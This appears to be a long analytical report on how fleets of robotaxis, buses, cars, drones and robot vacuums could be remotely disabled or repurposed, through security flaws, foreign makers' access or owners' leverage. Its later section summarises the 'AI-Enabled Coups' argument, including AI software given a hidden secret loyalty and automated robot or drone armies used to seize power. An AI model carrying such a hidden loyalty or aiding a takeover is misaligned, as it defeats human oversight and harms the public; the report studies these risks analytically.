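In July 2025, Riley Walz, a software engineer, organized a prank on Waymo that needed no hacking. He gathered 50 people at dusk on San Francisco's longest dead-end street, and they all ordered cars at once. Nobody got in, and the cars left after about ten minutes. Waymo charged each person a $5 no-show fee, so the prank cost about $250 in total.

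Waymo stopped rides only within two blocks, according to Walz, whom Bedigan (2025) quotes in *Road to nowhere*. *A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos ordered* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo disabled rides until the next morning, which sounds more like a citywide shutdown. Walz also thought the event was not much different from the end of a big concert, which seems about right for 50 cars. Someone could try the same thing on a larger scale by using false accounts instead of real people, though a limit on how many cars may head for one street would prevent most of it.

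### Kia and Subaru

Carmakers now let owners unlock and start their cars from a phone, so the makers' servers can do it too. In June 2024 researchers found flaws in Kia's systems that let them unlock and start a car when they knew only its number plate. The attack took about 30 seconds and worked even if the owner had no active subscription. The researchers could also get the owner's name, address and phone number (Curry, 2024, *Hacking Kia*).

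The flaws affected Kias made after 2013 (Paganini, 2024, *Hacking Kia cars made after 2013 using just their license plate*), but newer cars were much more exposed. In Curry's table of models, the researchers could locate and unlock every 2025 version and start all but one. On several, they could also use a camera. They could do none of this on most of the 2018 versions. Over those seven years, Kia had gained remote access to many more of its cars' functions. Kia fixed the flaws by mid-August and found no sign that anyone had used them maliciously.

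In November 2024 Curry and a colleague, Shubham Shah, got into a Subaru administration tool. *Hacking Subaru* reports that it gave them access to every vehicle and customer account in Subaru's connected service in the United States, Canada and Japan. They could start, stop, lock and unlock a car, and see everywhere it had been in the past year to within five metres. Subaru fixed the flaw within 24 hours, according to SecurityWeek (2025). Since the tool was for administrators, some Subaru staff presumably had the same access legitimately.

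SecurityWeek notes that in 2023 Curry and six others found flaws affecting cars from 16 makers, so these two companies were not unusually careless. The maker is also not always at fault. Combs's *Driverless vehicles are now in hackers' crosshairs* recounts how David Colombo, a German teenager, reached 25 Teslas in 13 countries. He got in through a program that some owners had added themselves.

### The robot vacuums

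In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to use a video game controller to steer a new robot vacuum from DJI, the world's largest maker of drones. When Azdoufal's home-made app connected to DJI's servers, they gave it an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. The app could show live pictures from strangers' homes, turn on microphones and collect floor plans, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (2026). TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* (2026) adds that Azdoufal could also control any of the machines.

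Robotaxis use the same arrangement as the robot vacuums, with thousands of self-driving machines with cameras all connected to one company's servers. The vacuum company's servers failed at the basic task of checking which machines belonged to which user, and that single failure exposed all the vacuums.

DJI said it had found the problem itself in late January and fixed it with patches on 8 and 10 February. The first patch did not reach all of DJI's servers. A company spokesperson said the flaw was fixed, but shortly afterwards Azdoufal showed a journalist that thousands of vacuums were still reporting in. At least two other weaknesses were still unfixed in mid-February, according to DroneXL (2026).

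### What each break-in gained

The cases fall into four classes, depending on the most an outsider could do. The first is access to data, which is the mildest for traffic but may be the worst for privacy. The second is control of the locks and engine, which helps a thief or stalker, though a car started remotely normally still needs its key to be driven away. The third is misdirected trips, in which vehicles go to the wrong place but their drivers or software still keep them from hitting anything. The fourth is control of motion, in which the outsider can brake, steer or move the vehicle.

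| Case | Vehicles exposed | Most that an outsider gained | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep, 2015 | 1.4 million | Motion, shown on one car | Days for the network, two years for the cars |
| Tesla Model S, 2016 | Not published | Motion, shown on one car | Ten days |
| Tesla's server, 2017 | About 200,000 | Motion over a few dozen feet, shown on one car | Hours to days |
| Yandex Taxi, 2022 | Several dozen misdirected | Trips | Not published |
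| Kia, 2024 | Millions | Locks and engine, some cameras | About two months |
| Subaru, 2024 | All in its connected service in three countries | Locks and engine, a year of locations | One day |
| Waymo, 2025 | 50 misdirected | Trips | Rides stopped nearby until morning |
| DJI vacuums, 2026 | Nearly 7,000 | Motion, cameras and microphones | Two patches, with gaps |

In every case where someone controlled a road vehicle's motion, they controlled one car at a time. Hughes could apparently have sent the Summon command to many Teslas but tried it on one. Robot vacuum cleaners were the only machines that an outsider could apparently have driven by the thousand.

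One explanation is that reaching the brakes and steering is much harder than reaching an account. The other is that these researchers were honest, so they had no reason to try a second car once the first had proved the point, and they had good legal reasons not to. Both are probably true, so the table is a poor guide to what a determined, malicious intruder could do.

### Attacks on robotaxis and their operators

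As of December 2026, no intruder is publicly known to have taken control of a robotaxi fleet. The same appears to be true of delivery drones, although less has been written about their security. This is only modestly reassuring, because a company that caught an intruder early might never announce it.

VicOne's *Beyond the Vehicle* surveys robotaxi incidents and lists no takeover. The worst are a car that fell into a construction pit and the power cut that stopped Waymo's cars in San Francisco. VicOne, which sells security to carmakers, also searched criminal forums and messaging channels and found 2,334 records about robotaxi services. Some people there were trying to get into operators' back ends and their suppliers' systems. One claimed to have access to the engineering systems of a major parts maker that works on autonomous vehicles. VicOne accepts that such access does not directly give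 anyone control of a fleet, but it could reveal how the vehicles are built and make a later attack easier.

The nearest thing to an attack on a robotaxi operator happened in Tokyo in the early hours of 11 July 2026, when malware got into the systems of Nihon Kotsu, Japan's largest taxi company. The company shut those systems down to contain the damage, which left it without online booking or telephone dispatch, according to *Malware Hits Japan’s Largest Taxi Company Nihon Kotsu, Services Temporarily Suspended* (Paganini, 2026).

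Nihon Kotsu is also Waymo's partner in Tokyo. Its staff have supervised Waymo's cars there during testing, and the companies plan a driverless service for 2027, according to Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027*. There is no indication that the malware affected Waymo's cars. But a driverless fleet that lost its dispatcher would receive no jobs, whereas taxi drivers could still pick people up from the kerb. Ordinary criminals who wanted only a ransom could therefore take a driverless fleet out of service.

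### How far isolation helps

Waymo and Tesla told the Senate that they rely on isolating their driving controls from outside connections. Even Electrek, which disputed Tesla's account of its own record, said that Tesla's security has improved dramatically since 2017 and that there is no evidence of a malicious takeover.

Isolating the driving controls in this way is useful. In the Jeep, researchers reached the brakes through a flaw in the entertainment system, and a better barrier between the two might have stopped them. But a car that receives new driving software wirelessly is never completely isolated, because the update channel is a deliberate opening. The car's safety then depends on the signature check and on the people who hold the signing keys. Isolation also doesn't protect against false trips or false stop commands, because the car is supposed to obey commands of those kinds.

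An intruder who reached the driving controls might be hard to notice. Gunter and colleagues interfered with a real car's adaptive cruise control, the feature that keeps a set distance from the car ahead, so that it slowed down briefly at random. Two well-known methods for spotting false messages inside a car failed to detect the interference. In their simulations, stronger interference was easier to detect, so an intruder who wanted to stay hidden would have to cause less disruption. In *Collective behavior and emergent risks*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2017) modelled an attack that would be impossible to miss, in which an intruder disables many connected cars at the same moment.

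Yangjiao Chen, who runs driving experiments on hacked vehicles at Georgia Tech, told Combs that hacking is not necessarily high on the list of concerns about autonomous vehicles, but that nobody should overlook it.

### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Finding a flaw in a car or its servers used to take skill and months of patience, so few people could do it. Louay Abdelkader of QNX, which makes software for cars, told Hong that AI has dramatically shortened the work. His company sells a remedy for the problem, so he has a commercial interest in saying this. The DJI case fits his claim to some extent, because Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers.

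Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, takes the case as a sign that people with less technical knowledge can now find such flaws. The case supports this less than it seems to, partly because Azdoufal is a software engineer. AI helped him reach the servers, but getting past them took no cleverness because they barely checked access.

Tests on other software leave little doubt that AI is getting better at both finding and repairing flaws. In a contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, concluded in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used programs, and repaired 43 of them. AI models have become far stronger since. By April 2026 Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, was calling for urgent international cooperation over the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model from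 the AI company Anthropic. None of this evidence measures how well AI finds flaws in vehicles.

If AI speeds up both sides, the outcome depends largely on how long repairs take. Suppose that attackers find a particular flaw at an average rate of *a* per year, that the company finds it at a rate of *d*, and that a repair takes *r* years to reach the whole fleet. If both sides search independently and at random, the chance that attackers find the flaw before the repair is complete is:

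1 − [*d* / (*a* + *d*)] × e^(−*ar*)

The fraction in brackets is the chance that the company finds the flaw first. The exponential term is the chance that attackers then fail to find it while the company repairs it.

Suppose the company would take one year on average to find a flaw, and attackers would take ten. If the repair then takes a day, attackers have a 9 per cent chance of finding the flaw before it is fixed. If the repair takes a year, they have an 18 per cent chance. If AI makes both searches ten times faster, the risk is still 9 per cent with a one-day repair but rises to 67 per cent with a one-year repair.

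Robotaxi operators should be closer to the first case. Tesla and Subaru each fixed a serious flaw in their servers within about a day, and an operator can call its own cars back to a depot, which Fiat Chrysler could not do with 1.4 million vehicles that belonged to other people. A flaw in the vehicles themselves would take longer to fix, especially if the operator tries the repair on a few cars first, which protects against a faulty fix but gives attackers extra days. DJI's partial patch also shows that a company may believe it has fully fixed a flaw when it has not.

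Attackers also have the advantage of needing only one flaw. If a fleet has ten flaws like the one above, the chance that attackers reach at least one before it is repaired is about 60 per cent, even if each repair takes only a day. The company's main advantage is that it has the source code and can search for flaws and remove them before release, when no cars are exposed.

AI probably helps a large operator that searches its own code and repairs it quickly more than it helps the people attacking it. Attackers probably gain more when a company rarely searches its code or is slow to repair it. Some of these companies will be connected to a fleet they don't run, such as a parts supplier, a local taxi partner, or a vehicle maker that keeps a connection to what it has sold. A Norwegian test in 2025 found that kind of maker's connection in Chinese-built Yutong buses.

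## The foreign-supplier view: the maker's access is the danger

The company that built a vehicle often has remote access to it. Bus companies and car owners accept this because it lets the maker correct software and diagnose faults without a workshop visit. Security officials in several Western countries see this access as the main danger when the maker is Chinese. They argue that the Chinese government could order the company to use it against its own customers. Defences against hackers would not help, because the company would be using access it already has.

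The most careful official version of this argument is in a consultation paper from Norway's transport ministry, Samferdselsdepartementet's *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026). The ministry accepts that any modern bus, including a diesel one, may have the same weakness, and it does not claim that Chinese buses have worse software. It also considers it unlikely that Chinese actors would launch a direct cyberattack on their own country's vehicle brands.

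The concern is what happens if relations with China deteriorate. In a crisis, Norway would need buses to evacuate civilians and move soldiers. Norway's security authority, NSM, thinks sabotage is easier to prepare when almost the whole supply chain is in a country that has no security cooperation with Norway. Without new measures, buses from such countries could make up about 60 per cent of the Norwegian fleet by 2033.

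### What Chinese law requires

Officials who make this argument usually cite China's 2017 National Intelligence Law. Article 7 states, in translation, that "any organisation or citizen shall support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work", and that they must do so "in accordance with the law". Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask for this help, though the Chinese verb can mean either "request" or "demand". Article 8 requires the agencies to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations.

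Lawyers disagree about how far these duties reach. Chinese officials have said repeatedly that no Chinese law makes companies install back doors or break the laws of other countries. Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, also argued for a narrow reading of its obligations in a legal opinion it submitted to American regulators in 2018. But Article 7 contains no territorial limit, and the Chinese authorities can reach a bus maker's engineers in China even if they cannot reach its importer in Oslo.

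It is also unclear whether "intelligence work" includes disabling a vehicle. The phrase easily covers handing over passenger data, but stopping a city's buses is sabotage, and China's defence mobilisation law might be a more natural basis for ordering it.

Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, responded to Huawei's opinion by arguing that the law's wording matters less than whether a company could refuse a government order. A Chinese company that received such an order would have no independent court to turn to. Clarke's argument is the better one, and it means that a narrow reading of Article 7 offers foreign customers little protection. It doesn't show that Beijing has ever given such an order to a vehicle maker, or would want to.

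### Two buses in a mine

Viseth (2026) reports in *Ruter vil kjøpe flere busser fra Europa* that Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, has more than 300 Chinese-built buses from Yutong and BYD. To learn what the makers could do with such buses, Ruter began a project in 2025 named Lion Cage. Testers drove a brand-new Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL into a disused mine west of the city, where the rock blocked outside radio signals.

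Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the VDL bus could not receive over-the-air updates, but the Yutong could. Yutong had direct access to each of its buses for updates and diagnostics through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. The connection also reached the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could, in theory, stop a bus or make it unusable.

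Ruter found a maintenance connection that someone could misuse to stop a bus. It did not report that anyone had stopped one that way, even in the mine. Many news reports still called this a kill switch. For example, newmobility.news' *Worries about Chinese Yutong buses’ remotely operated ‘kill switch’* (2025) stated that Yutong had built one into its buses, which goes further than the evidence.

Yutong could not drive the bus either. Ruter said nobody can operate its buses remotely, according to Associated Press' *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025). Of the four ways to repurpose a fleet, the test therefore gives evidence only for halting it, along with some data collection.

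The findings on data are less clear. Ruter first reported that the cameras on the buses had no internet connection. Ruter's *How we work with preparedness and security*, updated in June 2026, states that the cameras do send images over the internet using equipment added after purchase, but only to the companies that operate the buses. Viseth reports that other data, which was supposed to go to storage in Germany, also ended up in China.

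The testers also found flaws in a Chinese software-update platform that Yutong uses. The platform's provider has since fixed them. Hackers could therefore get in through a maker's connection even if the maker never misuses it.

### What Ruter changed

The Yutong bus was easy to protect because its systems were barely connected to one another and all outside contact with its critical functions went through a single point. Ruter could isolate the bus by blocking that point. It began developing firewalls to keep control local and introduced a way to delay incoming signals so that its staff could examine updates before they reached the bus. It also tightened the security requirements in its tenders and planned to test more vehicles in 2026.

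A delay is a good defence against a sudden order to stop every bus, because someone could check the order before it took effect, but it is less effective against a harmful function hidden in an ordinary update months earlier. Ruter can see that an update has arrived, but without the source code it would struggle to work out everything the update does. Samferdselsdepartementet cites a warning from NSM about hidden back doors placed in digital components for later use.

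The easy fix may not last either, because Ruter's experts expect the next generation of buses to be more connected and harder to isolate. They compared the digital functions of today's buses to those of a car from 2016. Singapore has a simpler solution. Its transport minister told parliament in January 2026 that updating a public bus there requires authorised staff on site with a cable, according to *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from the Singaporean research institute RSIS. This is slower and needs more staff, but it removes the maker's remote access to the bus.

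### The Danish and British reviews

In August 2025, Denmark's largest public transport company, Movia, had already asked the country's civil-protection agency about Chinese buses. *Opdateret faktanotat fra Movia om kinesiske elbusser* (2025), a file from Copenhagen's finance department, Økonomiforvaltningen, contains the agency's answer. The agency knew of no case of anyone remotely disabling an electric bus, Chinese or otherwise. It advised Movia to consider whether a compromised component shared by many buses could allow an attack on the whole fleet, and to take account of China's 2017 intelligence law when judging its suppliers.

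The file also shows that in November 2025 Movia needed 613 electric buses to run a full weekday service. Yutong had made 262 of them, BYD 131 and another Chinese company, Golden Dragon, 27. An intruder who took over Yutong's servers could at worst halt 43 per cent of the service, while an order from Beijing to all three makers could halt 69 per cent. Buying from several Chinese companies therefore limits the damage from a hacker but not from the Chinese government, which is why the Norwegian ministry wants buyers to spread purchases across countries as well as makers.

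In September 2026 Movia published an assessment by the consultancy EY, which found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk than others. EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* points out that EY worked from questionnaires and documents and did not test any buses. Such a review can show whether a maker has the right written procedures, but not what the maker's connection can reach. Movia evidently did not consider the matter closed, since less than two weeks later Hemmer-Hansen (2026) reported in *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* that it would tighten security.

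The British government ran its own investigation from November 2025 to January 2026. It agreed with Ruter that remotely disabling the buses was technically possible, but found no evidence that anyone had done it, and British operators remained free to buy them, according to RSIS.

Changing supplier would be slow and modestly expensive. Movia estimated that European electric buses would add between 2.2 and 4.5 per cent to its operators' costs. Some of its contracts could run until 2041, and it cannot demand different buses partway through a contract. A city that stopped trusting a maker during a crisis would therefore still have that maker's buses.

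### Yutong's reply and the question of a fair comparison

Yutong called remote interference "technically impossible". It said that its update system is not physically connected to the steering, propulsion or brakes, that it updates a bus only with the operator's approval, and that these updates affect comfort, displays and diagnostics. It also said that it stores European data in Frankfurt and uses the data only for maintenance and to improve performance.

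This is hard to reconcile with what Ruter found. An electric bus does not move without power, even if, as Yutong might argue, the power supply is separate from propulsion. Yutong's promise to ask for approval is also about its own behavior, and is little evidence of what its system would allow. The British finding supports Ruter here.

The choice of buses was a better ground for criticism. Ruter compared a new Yutong with an older VDL that had no over-the-air updates, so the test was almost bound to find a difference. Sustainable Bus' *Ruter identifies cybersecurity risks in connected electric buses during tests* attributes the difference to the age of the technology and notes that a new Mercedes bus, the eIntouro, can also receive such updates. Movia said the Norwegian advisers who presented the findings had also described this as a problem for all vehicles with such electronics. Ruter now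 says its findings were not about where a bus was made.

The objection refutes the claim that Chinese buses are less secure than European ones. It weakens the officials' argument less, because that argument requires only that the access exists and that a hostile government could compel the company that has it. The test showed that the access exists in one model of bus, but testing buses cannot show whether a government could compel the company.

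An Australian demonstration in September 2026 had a similar limit. For a television programme, the security company Fortify Labs simulated what a maker could do to a connected BYD pickup. According to its *BYD Shark 6* (2026), staff first needed physical access to the vehicle, and then used their own connection instead of BYD's. BYD objected that the "hacker" had tapped into the wiring, according to Carscoops' *BYD Says ‘Hacker’ Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring* (2026). The demonstration shows how much someone could do with a maker's level of access, but it is not evidence of what BYD's own connection can do. Fortify Labs says that the risk applies to makers from every country.

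Norwegian bus companies have a more practical complaint. Lunde (2025), writing for the industry, argued that every bus in service meets the official requirements and that any restriction would make buses more expensive for counties already short of money. If NSM believes that too many Chinese buses are dangerous, Lunde wrote, it should say whether the limit is 20, 40 or 60 per cent. The ministry's proposal sets no limit, and the ministry asked those it consulted whether there should be one and what it should be. The proposal would advise counties to buy a substantial share of their buses from countries with which Norway has security cooperation, and would let them depart from the zero-emission rule where security required it. Stortinget's *Innstilling fra transport- og kommunikasjonskomiteen* records a motion by some members of parliament to stop buying Chinese buses altogether.

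### The American ban on Chinese car software

The United States has gone much further than Norway. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule on connected passenger cars. From model year 2027, nobody may import or sell a car whose connectivity or automated driving software comes from a company under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. From model year 2030, the rule also bans importing connectivity hardware from such companies, including the modem that links a car to the mobile network. Carmakers with these ties may not sell connected cars in the United States from model year 2027, even if they build them there.

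The rule took effect in March 2025, and its software ban begins with 2027 models, which went on sale during 2026. The ban keeps the driving software of Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide out of American robotaxis. The rule does not cover heavier vehicles. The department had planned a separate rule for trucks and buses, but Reuters reported in February 2026 that the government had put on hold a ban on Chinese electric trucks and buses before a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents.

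One exception closely fits the supplier-access argument. A car may keep Chinese software written before 17 March 2026, as long as no company with Chinese or Russian ties maintains or alters it after that date. The department was evidently less worried about old code than about a company that could still change it. The exception would still allow old code that already contained a back door.

### Waymo's Chinese-built vans

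The Chinese-built vehicles that troubled Senator Moreno are Waymo's electric Ojai vans. They already make up about a third of Waymo's cars registered in Texas. Their maker, Zeekr, is part of the Geely group.

Waymo responds that Zeekr supplies only the basic vehicle, without equipment to communicate with its maker. Waymo then adds its own sensors, computers, driving software and mobile connection in the United States. If that is accurate, Zeekr has no supplier access in the ordinary sense. Waymo would then be in a stronger position than Ruter was, because it removed the maker's connection before the vehicle entered service instead of filtering it afterwards.

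Some dependence remains. The van's brakes, steering and battery have their own small computers, and Waymo presumably did not write all of their software. That software could contain a hidden fault, but Zeekr could not choose when to trigger it without a connection to the van. Waymo also needs spare parts, which China could withhold without touching any software. Norway's transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet) raises the same concern about buses, which can stop running if a supplier withholds components or servicing. A parts shortage would take vehicles off the road over months instead of seconds, but it is a much more ordinary form of pressure, and a government could apply it without admitting to sabotage.

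### Foreign-made drones

American restrictions on foreign drones began with the armed forces in 2017, when the US Army told its units to stop using aircraft from DJI. Congress later barred federal agencies from buying Chinese drones. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which must approve any device with a radio before it can be sold, stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones and some of their main components. It exempted certain products in January 2026. Owners may keep flying their existing drones, and shops may sell models that the commission had already approved. DJI, which denies that its drones are a security risk, challenged the decision in court.

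DJI has openly shown how much influence a maker keeps over drones it has sold. For years its software prevented pilots from taking off in many restricted areas, such as those around airports. In January 2025 DJI replaced most of these blocks in the United States with warnings that pilots could dismiss. It had a good reason, since the aviation regulator doesn't require such blocks and responsibility lies with the pilot. Still, a company in Shenzhen used a software update to change where a large share of America's drones could fly.

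The foreign-supplier argument doesn't explain the commission's decision well, because the decision applies to drones from every foreign country, including allies whose companies Beijing cannot compel. The decision seems at least partly meant to help American manufacturers. It also has little direct effect on who controls the largest delivery fleets, since Wing and Zipline design their own aircraft and run them from their own back ends.

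### Chinese cars at military sites

Several armed forces have restricted Chinese cars. Israeli media reported in November 2025 that the army was withdrawing about 700 Chinese-made cars issued to officers. Poland barred Chinese-made cars from military sites in February 2026 and told personnel not to connect work phones to them. In Britain, newspapers reported in 2025 that some military sites had told staff to park cars with Chinese components well away from sensitive buildings.

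These measures are mainly meant to prevent spying. A modern car has cameras, microphones and a record of where it has been, and keeping it outside the gate removes most of the spying risk. It doesn't prevent the maker from stopping the car on a public road. The restrictions are therefore good evidence that governments worry about data from Chinese cars, but weak evidence that they expect anyone to stop the cars remotely.

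Chinese officials evidently worry about American makers much as officials in Oslo and Washington worry about Chinese ones, and China took the same precaution first. In March 2021 its military barred Teslas from its compounds because of their cameras. Elon Musk replied that Tesla would be shut down if it used its cars to spy in China or anywhere else, and later that year the company set up a data centre in China to store Chinese customers' data there. Some Chinese sites lifted their restrictions in 2024, after an industry body found that Tesla's locally built cars met national data rules.

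### Whether a supplier would use its access

No vehicle maker is publicly known to have used its connection to stop a foreign customer's fleet of buses, cars or drones. The nearest case is that of John Deere, an American company, which remotely shut down its combine harvesters after Russian forces stole them in Ukraine and took them to Chechnya. Kollektivtrafikkforeningen (2025), Norway's public transport association, recalled the case in a letter to the transport ministry. Few people outside Russia objected to the shutdown, but it shows that a maker can disable a vehicle in another country against the will of whoever has it, and will do so if it thinks the cause is good enough.

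Makers may also have commercial motives. In 2022 several trains built by Newag, a Polish company, would not start after a competitor had serviced them. Security researchers working for the competitor reported finding code that disabled trains in such circumstances. Newag denies responsibility, and the trains appear to have locked themselves without a remote command. Reuters reported that in November 2024 someone in China remotely disabled solar power equipment in the United States and elsewhere, in an incident connected to a dispute between the Chinese maker Deye and an American company. Neither case is known to have involved a government order. They suggest that a supplier is more likely to switch something off because of a commercial dispute than as part of a plan for war.

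Yutong has strong reasons not to do anything of the kind. It sold 17,149 buses abroad in 2025 and earned more from them than from its sales in China, EconoTimes reports. If it stopped one city's buses, customers everywhere would have to assume that theirs could be next. Musk used the same argument to defend Tesla in China, and in peacetime it is convincing. It is least convincing in a war or a blockade, when a government might willingly sacrifice a company's exports. The Norwegian officials have that situation in mind. RSIS adds that a government might not need to stop anything, since the threat alone could influence another country's decisions.

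The argument is stronger for driverless vehicles. Ruter can delay or block Yutong's signals without interrupting service, because a bus needs nothing from Yutong to complete its route. A robotaxi company that rents its driving software from Pony.ai or Baidu can't block the developer's signals for long, because it relies on the developer for corrections and new maps. The developer can also change how the car steers and brakes, which Yutong apparently could not. A local operator could insist on approving each update itself, but this would offer little protection unless the operator had access to the source code and people able to understand it.

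Zagreb has already taken on this dependence, and London may do so in 2027. *Førerløse biler med teknologi fra Kina på vej til København* (Sjöberg, 2026) reports that driverless cars with Chinese technology are also on their way to Copenhagen, where worries about spying and road safety remain. A city that chose an American developer would avoid the risk of an order from Beijing but would depend just as heavily on a company it does not control.

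## The private-power view: an owner could turn a fleet into leverage

The worry about foreign makers is that a government would order a company to misuse its access. Other researchers worry that a fleet's owner could decide alone to use the fleet as leverage to get something from a city or state that the owner could not get through persuasion or the courts.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the fullest argument of this kind. It describes how a few people, or even one, might use AI to seize control of a country. It focuses on military systems and AI far more capable than today's, so applying it to robotaxis or delivery drones requires a separate argument.

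### How machines could replace accomplices

The report starts from the fact that rulers have always needed other people. Soldiers have to carry out a coup, officials have to run the government afterwards, and workers have to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gave the example of a military government in Ghana that handed back power because so much of society was unhappy with it. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect each other to do the same.

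Machines could remove this check. If robots could do everything a soldier does, their obedience would depend on their design. Forethought describes three ways very few people could end up in control. Leaders could openly have the machines built to follow their personal orders, a developer could hide a secret loyalty in the software, or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself. A ruler could also use such machines to replace striking workers.

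Davidson told AXRP that plotters could seize power with the secret loyalty of 10 per cent of an automated army if the rest did nothing in a crisis. The claim draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds by convincing soldiers that it has already succeeded, because most soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and finish on the winning side. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and a few important buildings, announce their victory and rely on nobody contradicting them.

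Forethought imagines a company that uses AI to automate its research and then its factories, until it owns a vast number of general-purpose robots and needs hardly any employees. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots manufacture an army of tiny drones, which take over the capital. Davidson said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that the company might not have to build any weapons if everyone knew it could convert its factories to make them within a few months.

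Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson, found this the strangest of his scenarios because the American military is very powerful and would presumably see the danger coming. Davidson acknowledged that he knew of no private group that had developed a new technology and used it to take over a country. But he thought the company's growth might look harmless for years. The company could describe its machines as general-purpose robots, the law might be unclear, and a president allied with the company might choose not to look closely.

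That reply is fair if the company's technology is years ahead of everyone else's. Without such a lead, the army would have similar machines and far more experience of using them. According to the report itself, AI would need abilities far beyond those of 2025 before it notably raised the risk of a coup. AI has improved quickly since then, but no army has replaced its soldiers with robots.

### Where the figure of 10,000 drones comes from

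When Wiblin asked for the smallest set of robots that could support a coup, Davidson answered "maybe as few as just 10,000 drones". The world's robotaxi fleets already total slightly more vehicles than that, though his figure was for drones.

The comparison is misleading because Davidson meant military drones that could seize buildings and intimidate people. He assumed the plotters would only need to take some symbolic targets, arrest politicians and keep other forces from intervening, without having to defeat the army. He also assumed they had AI that was very good at political strategy and could build alliances and make their force look larger than it was. He guessed the figure in conversation, without a calculation.

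Yevgeny Prigozhin's armed march towards Moscow in June 2023 suggests that the political assumptions matter more than the size of the force. Prigozhin, who controlled the Russian mercenary company Wagner, claimed to have 25,000 men. His forces took over a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don almost unopposed, but the regular army did not join him, and he called off the march within about a day.

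### What carries over to a taxi fleet

The part of the argument about accomplices applies quite well to robotaxis and does not depend on future technology. If a company replaces 4,000 taxi drivers with as many robotaxis, it may need only a few people to agree to an order that each of those drivers could have refused.

Suppose an owner wants to use all 4,000 vehicles for something plainly wrong, and only one person in ten would go along with it. With human drivers, the owner gets about 400 vehicles. In a driverless fleet where two employees must approve the command, there is a 1 per cent chance that both agree and the owner gets all 4,000. That averages out to 40 vehicles, so automation seems to make misuse less likely.

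However, an owner can choose whom to ask. If 20 employees are qualified to approve the command and each would decide independently, there is a 61 per cent chance that at least two would agree. An owner who knew the staff well could give those two the job, or hire two people for their obedience, but could not select 4,000 drivers this way.

The scenario's argument about factories applies much less well to robotaxis. The company in the scenario is dangerous because its robots can make weapons. Robotaxis cannot make anything, so a company that doubles its fleet is no closer to having an army. Humanoid robots would fit the argument better, and one fleet owner is trying to build those too.

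### Musk's "robot army"

Tesla is developing a humanoid robot, Optimus, for factory work and household chores. On a call with investors on 22 October 2025, Elon Musk said his biggest concern about his share of Tesla's votes was that he might build an "enormous robot army" and then lose his position. He wanted a strong influence over the robots, though not control, and said he did not "feel comfortable building that robot army" without that influence, according to AlphaStreet's *Tesla Inc (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

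The remark is less alarming in context. Shareholders were about to vote on a pay package that would give Musk more shares, and he was making the case for it. He evidently used "army" to mean a very large number of worker robots, since he had just described plans to make a million a year. He thought he should have a percentage of the votes in the mid-20s, which would give him a large say in the company but still let the other shareholders remove him "if I go insane". He was angry at ISS and Glass Lewis, two firms that advise investment funds on how to vote.

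About 75 per cent of shareholders voted for the package that November, according to Outlook Business' *Tesla Shareholders Approve Elon Musk’s Record $1 Tn Pay Package*. Musk owned roughly 15 per cent of Tesla at the time, and his stake could rise to about 25 per cent if the company meets targets that include delivering a million Optimus robots and having a million robotaxis in commercial operation. His voting power therefore depends partly on the size of the fleet.

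A merger could remove the safeguard Musk described. He has 85.1 per cent of the votes at SpaceX, his rocket company, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Before SpaceX sold shares to the public, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, three officials responsible for public pension money in New York and California, objected in *Letter to SpaceX re* to its plan to give insiders' shares ten votes each. They complained that public shareholders would have little say in choosing directors or removing managers.

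*SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion* (Rao and Hoffman, 2026) reports that the two companies were discussing a merger in October 2026, which Musk said would help them cooperate on chips, robotics and software. In *AI*, the commentator Parekh (2026) estimates that Musk would have about 74 per cent of the combined company's votes if SpaceX's special shares kept their extra votes. The companies had not agreed terms when Tesla's shareholders met on 3 December, and a deal would need the support of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled*.

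With 74 per cent of the votes, Musk would have about three times the share he himself suggested, and the other shareholders could not outvote him whatever he did with the fleet. His remarks are not evidence that he would use robots against anyone. Owners of other companies also have large voting shares. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have about half of its votes, and Robin Li has a majority at Baidu. Owners in that position can replace the executives who approve software releases.

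The robots are far from ready. Musk said in October 2026 that Tesla lacked the data to train Optimus and needed 10,000 to 20,000 of the robots just to practise (Stanciuc, 2026, *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*). *Elon Musk’s robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that some robotics experts think copying the human body is a mistake. One critic it quotes, RJ Scaringe, chairs a company building a different kind of factory robot, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

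### Three reported switch-offs

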